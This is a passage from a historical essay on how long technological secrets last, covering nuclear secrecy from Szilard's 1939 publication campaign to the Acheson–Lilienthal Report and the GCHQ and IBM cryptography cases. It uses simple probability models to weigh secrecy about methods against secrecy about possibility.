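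The record of first tests fits the argument less well. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, chose not to copy Los Alamos. Its first two bombs failed in 1953, and it had no successful test until 1955. If experience mattered that much, the first bombs of foreign programmes should often have failed too. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, they all worked, including those of France and China, which had no experienced designers to learn from and apparently did not copy an earlier bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their view. A capable country with enough time and staff can evidently develop the skill itself.

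They mention other reasons not to overstate the role of tacit knowledge. Earlier programmes show later ones how hard the task is. Engineers can learn some of the necessary skills in civilian nuclear power or in conventional weapons work. There may also be simpler ways to make a crude bomb that works.

Skill is hard to separate from everything else a programme needs. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists requirements besides fissile material and plants, including several kinds of specialist, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A country that takes nine years may have been short of several of these at once. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials and institutions. This claim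 is more cautious than that of uninvention and fits the evidence better.

### What secrecy about documents can add

Groves gets only partial support from all this. Making the bomb was much harder than understanding it, as he said, and rivals were slow to use American methods even after stealing them. But if documents are of limited use to people without the skill, classifying them achieves less than he hoped. Suppose, for simplicity, that a rival's project goes through three stages in turn. Its length is then

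*d* = *r* + *k* + *b*,

where *r* is the time it takes to rediscover what the documents contain, *k* is the time it takes to learn the skills they leave out, and *b* is the time it takes to build the plants. Keeping the documents secret adds only *r*. If *r* is one year, *k* two and *b* three, a thief who steals every file still needs five years instead of six. Hiring people who have done the work before could save some of the two years in *k* as well. A government that wants to protect its methods should therefore worry at least as much about its former staff as about its filing cabinets.

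Stolen papers can still save a rival a lot of money. With the documents from Fuchs and the Smyth Report, the Soviets were confident enough to try fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. A rival can be told which approach works in one sentence and needs no skill to understand it. This suggests that Groves may have been too relaxed about such information, which he let Smyth publish while he guarded engineering details that rivals found hard to use.

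Methods are also difficult to hide without hiding the science behind them. Quist recounts in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that a bill of December 1945 would have left basic research on nuclear energy free and restricted only the related technical information, but Congress found it difficult to separate the two. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead controlled nearly all information about atomic energy, including work by private citizens, from the moment anyone produced it.

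In November 1945 Groves asked a committee of scientists, chaired by Tolman, for advice on declassification. The committee doubted that concealing scientific information could contribute to national security for long. In its report, quoted in another part of Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, it saw probable good reasons for closely controlling much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years. But it thought that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" in the longer run, perhaps twenty years later. By this reasoning, a government should keep a method secret only while the delay to its rivals is worth more than the harm to its own research.

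### Many secrets instead of one

Hiding how a technology is made has a practical advantage over hiding that it is possible, because the method involves many secrets and a developer can still keep the others if one gets out. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, took advantage of this by dividing up its knowledge. According to Quist, people could see only the classified information they needed for their jobs. This policy significantly delayed the American work at least once.

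Suppose a method has ten parts, hiding each one adds 0.2 years to a rival's project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaking in any year. Hiding all ten adds two years at first. After five years, the developer can expect about 59 per cent of the parts to still be secret, adding about 1.2 years. If the secret that the technology is possible also has a 10 per cent chance of leaking each year, it has a 59 per cent chance of surviving for five years, but a leak removes all of its value. On average, the developer keeps the same share of the delay in both cases. The gradual loss is easier to manage because a developer who discovers one leak can still protect the other parts.

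The comparison looks worse for hiding the possibility if any one part of the method would reveal what the project is for. The possibility then stays hidden only if none of the ten parts leaks, and the chance of that over five years is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in two hundred.

This arithmetic assumes that the parts of the method leak independently, which is what dividing up the knowledge is meant to achieve. But one well-placed spy can take many of them at once. Fuchs worked on central parts of the design and handed over a description of the whole bomb. On the other hand, a rival that has most of the parts may still be unable to finish if the missing ones are essential. The former Los Alamos scientists in Britain could list the components of the American bomb and explain its principle, but the British still had to work out for themselves how to cast plutonium.

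## The case that neither secret buys much time

Eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory warned the American government that secrecy about the bomb would not protect the country for long. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. Both secrets still seemed intact then, because rivals had no proof that a bomb would work and the government had published nothing about how to make one.

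### The Franck Report

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the Americans might keep their lead in basic knowledge for a time by hiding their results, but that it was "foolish to hope that this can protect us" for more than a few years. It stated that "the fundamental facts of nuclear power are a subject of common knowledge". The British knew as much as the Americans about the wartime science, apart from specific engineering processes, and the French could catch up on the basic facts quickly. Soviet scientists had understood those facts in 1940, and their experience was "entirely sufficient to enable them to retrace our steps within a few years", however hard the Americans tried to conceal the work. Concealment would also be harder in peacetime, because the project's scientists would scatter to colleges and research institutes, and many would keep working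 on closely related problems.

Franck and his colleagues expected an arms race to start no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima.

However, they still saw some value in secrecy. They hoped for an international agreement to ban nuclear weapons, and proposed demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island to help bring one about. But if the government thought an agreement unlikely, they saw a strong case for not demonstrating the bomb. Other nations would then enter the race reluctantly, "on the basis of guesswork and without definite knowledge that the 'thing does work'". They believed that no secret about the bomb would last, but thought the delay from hiding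 that it worked might still be worth more than using the first bombs against Japan.

### "No secret to be kept"

After the war, former Manhattan Project scientists founded what became the Federation of American Scientists and campaigned against keeping nuclear research closed. They argued that there was "no secret to be kept", as Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *A tale of openness and secrecy*. Soviet scientists could discover the same physics as well as Americans could, they said, so secrecy would slow them only slightly and would seriously harm American science.

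Some politicians partly agreed. Shapin reports that in September 1945 Truman told his secretary of state there was no "precious secret" to steal. Two months later Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the Americans should guard their practical production methods, which scientists could not hand over as formulas.

In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania, led by an assistant professor named William Stephens, tested the scientists' claim. They had worked on radar during the war and had no connection with the bomb project. They read the published research and the Smyth Report, gave each other seminars on subjects in which none of them was an expert, and wrote up the results as a book. One chapter described the general principle of the Nagasaki bomb, which Smyth had left out and the government kept classified until 1951.

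The head of the Manhattan Project's declassification office accused Stephens and his colleagues of having seen secret reports. Stephens replied that one suspicious figure came from a newspaper and one suspicious word was in the dictionary. Groves still insisted that they remove the passage on bomb design, and they agreed. The book finally appeared in late 1948, and hardly anyone noticed it.

Nine people worked out the principle of the Nagasaki bomb in a few months of reading and discussion, well within the year that Smyth and Tolman's rule allowed, so hiding it may have gained very little time. But they started after Hiroshima, with Smyth's history to read, so they already knew a bomb was possible, and their work tests only the hiding of methods. They also could not be sure they were right until officials objected. William Parsons, the naval officer who was in charge of the bomb on the flight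 to Hiroshima, suspected that they had tried out their guesses on former Los Alamos physicists. And they had only an idea for a bomb, while Khariton's team had a detailed description and still took four years to build a working copy.

### Wellerstein on "the secret"

Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* describes how scientists fought the belief that a single "atomic secret" separated countries with a bomb from countries without one. Their own caution helped keep that belief alive. When they discussed the hydrogen bomb in public, they explained that secrecy prevented them from saying more, and their listeners concluded that they must be hiding a great secret.

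All of Edward Teller's early ideas for a hydrogen bomb failed, and the Americans had no workable design until early 1951. A spy who stole the American research in 1949 would have got ideas that did not work, although a rival could have saved time by learning that they had failed.

Howard Morland, whose article the government tried to suppress in 1979, had limited scientific training. He spent two years reading public sources and talking to physicists and former laboratory staff. Wellerstein concludes that a lack of information was not what stopped countries from building hydrogen bombs, since they also needed materials, practical skill and experience with fission bombs. He notes that no new country, with the possible exception of Israel, developed a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War. This is only weak evidence that publication was harmless, because only the few countries that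 had fission bombs could have used the design.

In his later history of nuclear secrecy, which Shapin reviews, Wellerstein calls the American system at best "security theatre". The Soviet Union and China could do the science without spies, and he thinks export controls on hard-to-make components, along with diplomacy and treaties, have slowed the spread of the bomb more than secrecy has. He also believes the US government could drop all its nuclear secrecy tomorrow without making the world measurably more dangerous. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that secrecy achieved nothing in 1945. Leaks, rediscovery and official releases have since made much of the original information public, so what remains secret may be worth far less than what the Americans were hiding then.

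### Controlling uranium instead of information

If other countries could learn the physics, a government that wanted to stop them from building bombs had to control something else. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out what. The group was made up of Oppenheimer, three industrial executives and its chair, David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

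They accepted that competent scientists throughout the world knew the main findings behind the bomb, and that secrecy offered no adequate defence. What made the problem manageable was that anyone making fissile material on a large scale had to start with uranium. Had it been possible to make a bomb from clay or iron, they wrote, the problem would have been vastly more difficult. (A limit on materials can only work for a technology that needs something scarce, as AI developers need specialised chips.)

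The consultants first considered letting each country run its own mines and plants under inspection, and unanimously rejected the idea. Much of the work is the same for nuclear power and for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. One type of enrichment plant alone would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also struggle to keep up with new technology, because they wouldn't know how to look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of.

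*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international authority that would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and run the dangerous plants itself. Inspectors would then no longer have to guess what a mine was for, because if anyone else opened one, that alone would be a "red light".

Franck and his colleagues had doubted that the Western powers could keep uranium from the Soviet Union. It covered a fifth of the world's land, and they thought it very unlikely to lack large deposits. The consultants instead proposed that every country, including the Soviet Union, give up its own supply, so their plan depended on Soviet consent.

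It also depended on enrichment plants being hard to hide. The consultants said the existing American plants were huge and probably always would be, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". Engineers later developed the gas centrifuge, which Shapin describes as relatively cheap and simple to conceal. So a government that relies on controlling materials still has reason to keep some methods secret, because a better method can make the materials easier to produce unseen.

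The consultants and Acheson's committee also estimated how much time a rival would save by learning the theoretical information that the United States would have to disclose when it presented the plan. The committee, which included Groves, thought the disclosure might cut as much as a year from the programme of a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years, but would make no appreciable difference to a slower programme. The consultants estimated in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that it might save "a year or so", or perhaps no significant time. They explained that theory could help a rival to rule out unworkable approaches, settle parts of the design earlier, and work on several stages at once.

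A year out of five is not much, but the estimate covers only part of the method. The consultants wrote that the American monopoly on knowledge should not end at once. They wanted to hold back practical knowledge of the plants until the authority was ready to run them, and knowledge of the bomb itself until later still. But they claimed that American security would depend on physical things, and "less and less" on "keeping nations and individuals ignorant".

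Nobody has tested the plan. According to Shapin, the United States took a version to the United Nations with conditions the Soviet Union would not accept, and the talks ended in stalemate. Meanwhile, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which focused on guarding knowledge.

### What secrecy costs the side that keeps it

Three military projects solved Wiener's equation separately, which shows how secrecy can slow the side that keeps it. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, he writes that he knew the equation was bound to come up in one of the other projects, and that "a very slight amount of consultation" would have told him about the third. The repeated work lost months and took up many years of expensive labour. He thought an enemy could have done as much harm only by making very valuable use of the solution. An enemy might not even have been able to use it, because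 American scientists understood such results partly through conversations that broke the security rules.

Wiener objected to treating knowledge as something a country can store. He argued that a library of secret papers loses its value as other countries keep learning, and that a country is safer if its scientists can go on making discoveries. "There is no Maginot Line of the brain," he wrote, referring to the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

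Secrecy can also leave a government short of the people it needs. After the arrest of Klaus Fuchs in 1950, the United States tightened political vetting and divided up knowledge more strictly. Shapin writes that this jeopardised the growth of the American arsenal just as the weapons laboratories needed as many talented scientists and engineers as they could get. Robert Vought had already had to defend his security clearance in late 1948, partly because he had helped to write the Pennsylvania book as a graduate student.

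How much these costs matter depends on what the government wants. If it wants to stay ahead, it has to subtract its own lost time:

change in lead = delay to the rival − delay to its own work.

If secrecy delays a rival by twelve months but also slows the leader by six to twelve, the lead grows by six months at most and may not grow at all. Wiener's estimate was for one equation, though, and a whole programme might not lose as much time.

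Someone who only wants fewer countries to have the bomb need not count slower American research against secrecy, since it does not help another country build one. They might even welcome it. Teller, who wanted more and better weapons, opposed nuclear secrecy. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told Wellerstein that Teller wanted every applied science department in America working on weapons. The scientists' movement was right that secrecy slows research, but that is an argument against secrecy only for people who want faster research.

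### What a few years can buy

Keeping a weapon secret for a short time is still valuable if the government can finish something useful before the secret gets out. Similarly, Wiener himself pointed out that coded orders to a small unit in combat are usually out of date within an hour or two, so it hardly matters if the enemy can read them after three hours.

Franck and his colleagues expected new production methods to let the United States build a substantial stockpile in five or six years, and they wanted to delay the race at least until then. The eight or ten years before other nations caught up might also be enough to disperse American industry and city populations, so that no small group of targets would be worth a surprise attack. They admitted that dispersal would be staggeringly difficult.

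They also saw that the time could be wasted. Without a demonstration, Congress and the public might not pay for further work, while leaks could prompt other countries to start. A later edited text, the Federation of American Scientists' *The "Franck Report"* (1945), adds that other nations might already know something of the American work. If so, postponing a demonstration would not prevent a race and would make those nations more suspicious. In the end, the Americans did not move their cities, and the negotiations failed.

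Secrecy can also make materials easier to control by reducing the number of countries that try to build a bomb. Suppose each country with its own programme has a 5 per cent chance of hiding a bomb from inspectors over ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 23 per cent with five such countries and about 64 per cent with twenty. Each new programme also adds mines and plants to watch. Even if secrecy only delays some countries, negotiators have fewer programmes to shut down and inspectors have time to get established.

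But too much secrecy would prevent such controls from working. Barnard and colleagues insisted that inspectors must know as much about the plants as the people running them, and that governments could not agree to a plan if they suspected the Americans of withholding something important. They therefore proposed that the United States release its secrets in stages, giving up each group only when the negotiations or the new authority needed it. On that schedule, the secrets about making the bomb had to last only until the authority controlled the uranium and was ready to take over research on explosives.

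## Whether possibility can be hidden

After Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb was possible, governments could argue only about whether to hide how it was made. In 1939 a few physicists had tried to keep even the possibility of a bomb out of the journals. They nearly got an agreement that spring, but by the time they got one, in the summer of 1940, much of what they had wanted to hide was already in print.

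### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, later a signatory of the Franck Report, had worried about nuclear secrecy since 1933, when he saw that a reaction might sustain itself if a neutron striking an atom could release two more. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind then. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

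In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons split uranium, and physicists around the world read about it early in 1939. They next had to find out whether a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. Szilard, by now in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while he took it to mean assuming that the chain reaction would work.

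On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was studying the same problem. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission experiments, but not secrecy. Weeks went by without a cable, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists, who had found the same thing, sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold them.

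Szilard and his friends wanted to protect the careers of physicists who kept quiet, so they planned for journals to receive papers as usual, to establish who was first, but not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. The leading British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its results. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

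Joliot refused Szilard's proposal in early April. The French cable called it very reasonable but too late. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia. If other people published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They expected the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They had probably also read an American press release which wrongly reported that the Washington group had published the same discovery first.

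On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is. After it appeared, George Thomson warned the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union. He concludes that Szilard's effort to keep such results secret came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

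He has a good case that the publication mattered, since only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the experiment and officials in at least two countries started programmes after reading about it. But an agreement would probably have caused a delay of months rather than years. Hahn's discovery was already public, and anyone who understood it could ask whether fission released neutrons. On 24 February an American news service had put the possibility of an explosive chain reaction in a headline. Secrecy might also have slowed the Allies, because the British work that Thomson began led to the 1941 report that helped persuade President Roosevelt to explore a bomb.

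### The review committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans and Soviets mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to impose secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. The only answer came in April 1940 from an admiral attending as an observer, who said the scientists could censor themselves if they wished.

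In February Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* not to print his own paper, in which he calculated that a reactor would probably work. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper in which he argued that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, letting Turner think there was an official policy, and Turner withdrew his paper too.

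The *Physical Review* of 15 June then published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, later called neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step of Turner's process, but McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped settle the argument over secrecy.

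Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist, had meanwhile got himself appointed head of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few researchers, with a promise to publish them eventually under their original dates. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit as France was falling that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Within weeks, Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, a year and a half before the United States entered the war. According to APS News (2024), a 1946 statement called for the release of research withheld during the war and described the army as wishing to relax its restrictions.

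Breit could withhold only what the journals had not yet printed. By the summer of 1940 any physicist could read that fission releases two or three neutrons and that the rare form of uranium, uranium-235, is the one that matters. Nobody had published that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of it. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked this out in Birmingham that spring and told the British government in secret. But Peierls had already published the method of calculation, after wondering whether he should. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian of the Soviet bomb explains that Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton used Peierls's paper to reach a figure of ten kilograms in 1941. The German invasion stopped their work, and their result did not appear in print until 1983.

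The Soviets had most of what they needed to suspect that a bomb was possible, regardless of what Breit did. In February 1941 the physicist V.A. Maslov wrote to the Soviet defence commissar to propose military work on atomic energy. He drew on recent papers and noted that most of them had been published abroad (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

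### The graphite measurement

The most useful thing the Americans withheld may have been a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium, but absorbs hardly any of them. Carbon was cheap and plentiful, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that it absorbed very few. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the Columbia papers go ahead the year before, changed his mind and asked Fermi to keep it secret.

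German scientists made their own measurements later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, but never got enough of it. Weart writes that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Fermi had published his carbon report. Quist calls the report probably the most important of the withheld papers, and thinks the German effort might have gone quite differently if the Germans had seen it.

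Mark Walker, in his 1989 history of the German project, argues that the mistaken measurement did not decide Germany's choice against graphite. Another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had worked out that impurities were to blame, and army officials knew that graphite would work if it was pure enough. They judged it too expensive to make and expected to get heavy water from occupied Norway. If Walker is right, the army would have learned nothing new from Fermi's number, though learning that the Americans had decided to build with graphite might still have convinced it that the expense was worthwhile.

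Either way, the Germans would have been a long way from a bomb even with a working reactor. In the same interview, Holloway cites an estimate that their whole project employed about 1,000 people. When the armaments minister Albert Speer asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer decided that the physicists were not serious. I therefore think the Germans may have lost their best chance of a wartime reactor because of the graphite secret, but they probably would not have built a wartime bomb without it either.

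This was a route secret, since the Germans knew that carbon was a candidate but not that it worked. Hiding that it worked helped only because the Germans got their own measurement wrong. A competent laboratory could have repeated Fermi's experiment in months, so guarding the result would have had little point under Smyth and Tolman's later rule. Their rule doesn't account for the chance that a rival will make a mistake and then stop looking.

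The silence also misled friendly scientists. French physicists who had escaped to England were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Accounts of the Soviet side differ. Weart says Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of the Leningrad physics institute, credit Igor Kurchatov with the idea of a graphite reactor in 1940, but they describe him considering heavy water in a lecture that November.

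### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1940, Georgy Flerov, one of Kurchatov's students, and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. Americans published no response to the result. According to JF Ptak Science Books, Igor Golovin, who worked with Kurchatov, later told the American weapons scientist Herbert York that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

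Flerov was serving in the air force when he looked for new research on uranium. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how he noticed that foreign journals, which had regularly published articles on the subject before the war, no longer did. He concluded that other countries had classified the work because they were trying to build a bomb. In 1942 he wrote to Kurchatov and to Sergei Kaftanov, the government's science official, and in April of that year he wrote to Stalin. He warned Stalin that once the West had a bomb, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the work in the Soviet Union.

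The letter to Stalin probably changed little. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* leaves open whether Stalin ever saw it, and a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books questions whether it would have made a difference by itself. Dyakov and Gurevich write that one letter did reach Kaftanov, who had visited Hahn's laboratory and understood the subject, and that the army released Flerov for research that summer. But by then the Soviet government also had reports from its spies. On 28 September Stalin signed the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), which ordered the Academy of Sciences to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Holloway traces this decree to information about German work. He adds that it led to a small research project and that Stalin made the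 bomb a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

Flerov had been pressing for nuclear research before he noticed the gap in the journals, and the discovery made him more determined. His story is important because his inference was correct and he needed only a library to make it.

### How much silence gives away

How far a reader should trust this kind of inference depends on what else could explain the silence. Suppose Flerov had begun by thinking there was a 20 per cent chance that the Americans had a secret bomb project. Suppose too that the journals would go quiet with probability 0.9 if they did and 0.1 if they did not. On seeing the silence, he should raise his estimate to

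(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

But physicists also stop publishing when they leave for other war work, as most Soviet physicists had. If those departures alone had a 0.6 probability of stopping publication, the estimate rises only to 0.27. Silence is most revealing when papers stop in one subject but continue in neighbouring ones, or when well-known researchers stop publishing in a field that had excited them a year before.

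Censors can make a drop in publications on a subject less noticeable. Breit's committee let innocuous papers through, which was more discreet than stopping them all. A government could go further and have its physicists keep publishing dull results, but this takes up their time, and somebody has to decide which results are dull. Even experts can misjudge this, as McMillan and Abelson did when they failed to see what their own letter gave away. It is better to impose secrecy before anyone has published on the subject, because then there is no drop to notice.

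Silence also reveals only part of the secret that a bomb is possible. Flerov could infer that the Americans thought a bomb worth attempting, but in April 1942 the Americans themselves did not know whether they would succeed. Such an inference will make a rival more confident only if the rival trusts their judgement. German physicists were still sceptical on the day of Hiroshima, when the British were holding ten of them in a country house fitted with hidden microphones. After the first BBC report, Heisenberg thought that some dilettante had misled the Americans into calling it an atomic bomb, and the physicists changed their minds only after a fuller broadcast later that evening. They knew as much published physics as anyone, yet they had gone the entire war without learning that a bomb was within reach.

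### Public-key cryptography

Cryptographers have needed much less effort to hide that a technique is possible. Until the 1970s, anyone who wanted to send coded messages first had to share a secret key with the recipient. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it. Most people in the field would have said this was impossible.

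In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote up a proof that encryption without a shared secret was possible in principle, though he had no practical way of doing it. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), Ellis was inspired by an unknown researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratories during the Second World War, who had suggested that the person receiving a call could drown out the speech by adding noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver knew what noise he had added and could remove it. The receiver could therefore do part of the work of hiding a message.

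His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* dates all three men's work to 1973, but their internal reports span several years. Cocks's is dated 20 November 1973, and Williamson's are from 1974 and 1976. So even inside GCHQ, people knew it was possible for almost four years before anybody knew how to do it.

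The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman reached the idea independently and published it in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon followed with a method, now called RSA, that was essentially the one Cocks had found. GCHQ said nothing until December 1997. A few days after Ellis died, it began to release the story with a history he had written ten years earlier. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. A later director of GCHQ published Ellis's first two papers, both from 1970. Their titles begin with "The Possibility of", as The Aperiodical notes.

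GCHQ kept the possibility of public-key cryptography secret for six years, although people often describe the secret as lasting twenty-seven. From 1976 it was public knowledge that public-key cryptography worked, and GCHQ was hiding only that it had discovered it first. The case shows that an agency can hold such a secret without a leak, but that doing so helps little once outsiders become interested in the same problem.

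### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had more success hiding a method of attacking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. In the early 1970s IBM was designing what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and banks used around the world. Its designers realised that an attacker could encrypt many pairs of messages that differed in a chosen way and study how the difference carried through to the coded versions. If some outcomes were more common than they should be, the attacker could gradually work out the key from them.

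In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, wrote that the IBM team had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's internal tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team decided not to explain those choices, because the explanation would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and would have reduced the United States' lead in cryptography. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack in Israel and published it in 1990. They found that DES resisted it unusually well, and that even small changes to the tables could make the cipher much weaker.

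Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for sixteen years, a long time for something anyone might have discovered with a pencil and a computer, and the secrecy had real effects. In 1987 Japanese engineers published a cipher called FEAL, which differential cryptanalysis later broke easily. They would presumably have designed it differently had they known of the attack.

Outsiders noticed the secrecy around DES, as Flerov had noticed the American silence about fission. The cipher was public, including its tables, but IBM and the NSA would not say how they had chosen the tables. Many researchers suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness for its own use, when the secrecy actually protected a strength. Flerov interpreted the American silence correctly because he already knew what fission might lead to. The critics of DES had never heard of differential cryptanalysis, so they explained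 the secrecy by something they had heard of.

### What the secrets that held had in common

The three cases differ in ways that help to explain how long each secret lasted.

| | Atomic bomb | Public-key cryptography | Differential cryptanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already published | Fission, its neutrons and the fuel | Nothing that pointed clearly to it | Nothing that pointed clearly to it |
| Visible use | None before August 1945 | None by GCHQ | A public cipher, with its purpose hidden |
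| People who knew | Few at first, then a huge project | A small group | A design team and part of the NSA |
| Outsiders searching | Physicists in several countries | A few academics by the mid-1970s | Few until the late 1980s |
| What ended it | Inference and spies, then use | Rediscovery in 1976 | Rediscovery by 1990 |

Prior publication was the main obstacle to secrecy in the nuclear case. When Szilard asked physicists to withhold new results, Hahn's was already public. Physicists could learn from the published work what to look for, and because papers had been appearing steadily, Flerov noticed when they stopped. Neither GCHQ nor IBM had this problem, because there was hardly any open research in cryptography when they began.

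A possibility secret also lasts longer if its owner doesn't need to use the technology where people can see it. But forgoing that use meant GCHQ got little from the ideas it found before Diffie and Hellman published them. Those ideas are now, as the U.S. Department of Defense puts it, "the foundation for most regularly-used security protocols on the Internet". IBM didn't have to choose between secrecy and use, because a defence can work without anyone knowing what it defends against. An offensive weapon can't easily be used without revealing that it is possible, and neither can an AI capability that a company wants to announce and sell.

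The number of people matters because any of them may talk, and the number of rivals matters because any of them may find the answer. Suppose each insider has a yearly leak rate of 0.005 and each rival group finds the secret at a yearly rate of 0.05. With *n* insiders and *m* rival groups, the chance that the secret survives for *t* years is

*e*^(−(0.005*n* + 0.05*m*)*t*).

With four insiders and one rival group, the secret has about a 50 per cent chance of lasting ten years. With forty insiders, the chance would fall to 8 per cent, so a bomb project with thousands of staff would have almost no chance of keeping the secret unless it hid its purpose from most of them, as the Manhattan Project did. With four insiders and five rival groups, the chance is 7 per cent. Even perfect security among the insiders would raise that only to 8 per cent, because nearly all the risk comes from the rival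 groups, which the developer does not control.

A developer can at least avoid encouraging other researchers to pursue the same discovery, by not hinting at it and not abruptly abandoning a subject. But it will usually have little idea how many might do so. In February 1939, Szilard thought Joliot was pursuing the same idea as he was. He was right, but partly by luck, because he had misunderstood a telegram that a secretary had opened by mistake. GCHQ could not have known in 1970 that Diffie and Hellman would take up the problem.

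The cryptographic cases may also make such secrets look easier to keep than they are. Historians know about these two because the organizations that kept them eventually disclosed them, and they measure how long each secret lasted by when academics published the same discovery. Foreign intelligence agencies may have made either discovery years earlier, and they would have had the same reasons as GCHQ and the NSA to keep it secret.

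## How much proof of possibility speeds up rivals

Historians know fairly well what foreign intelligence learned about nuclear weapons and when. Soviet agents were reporting on British and American bomb work from 1941, so Stalin had secret evidence that a bomb was possible almost four years before the public proof at Hiroshima. He did little in response until Hiroshima, after which he greatly increased the effort to build a Soviet bomb. But the war ended that same month, and the Soviets were also getting stolen designs and captured uranium, so the proof doesn't fully explain what followed.

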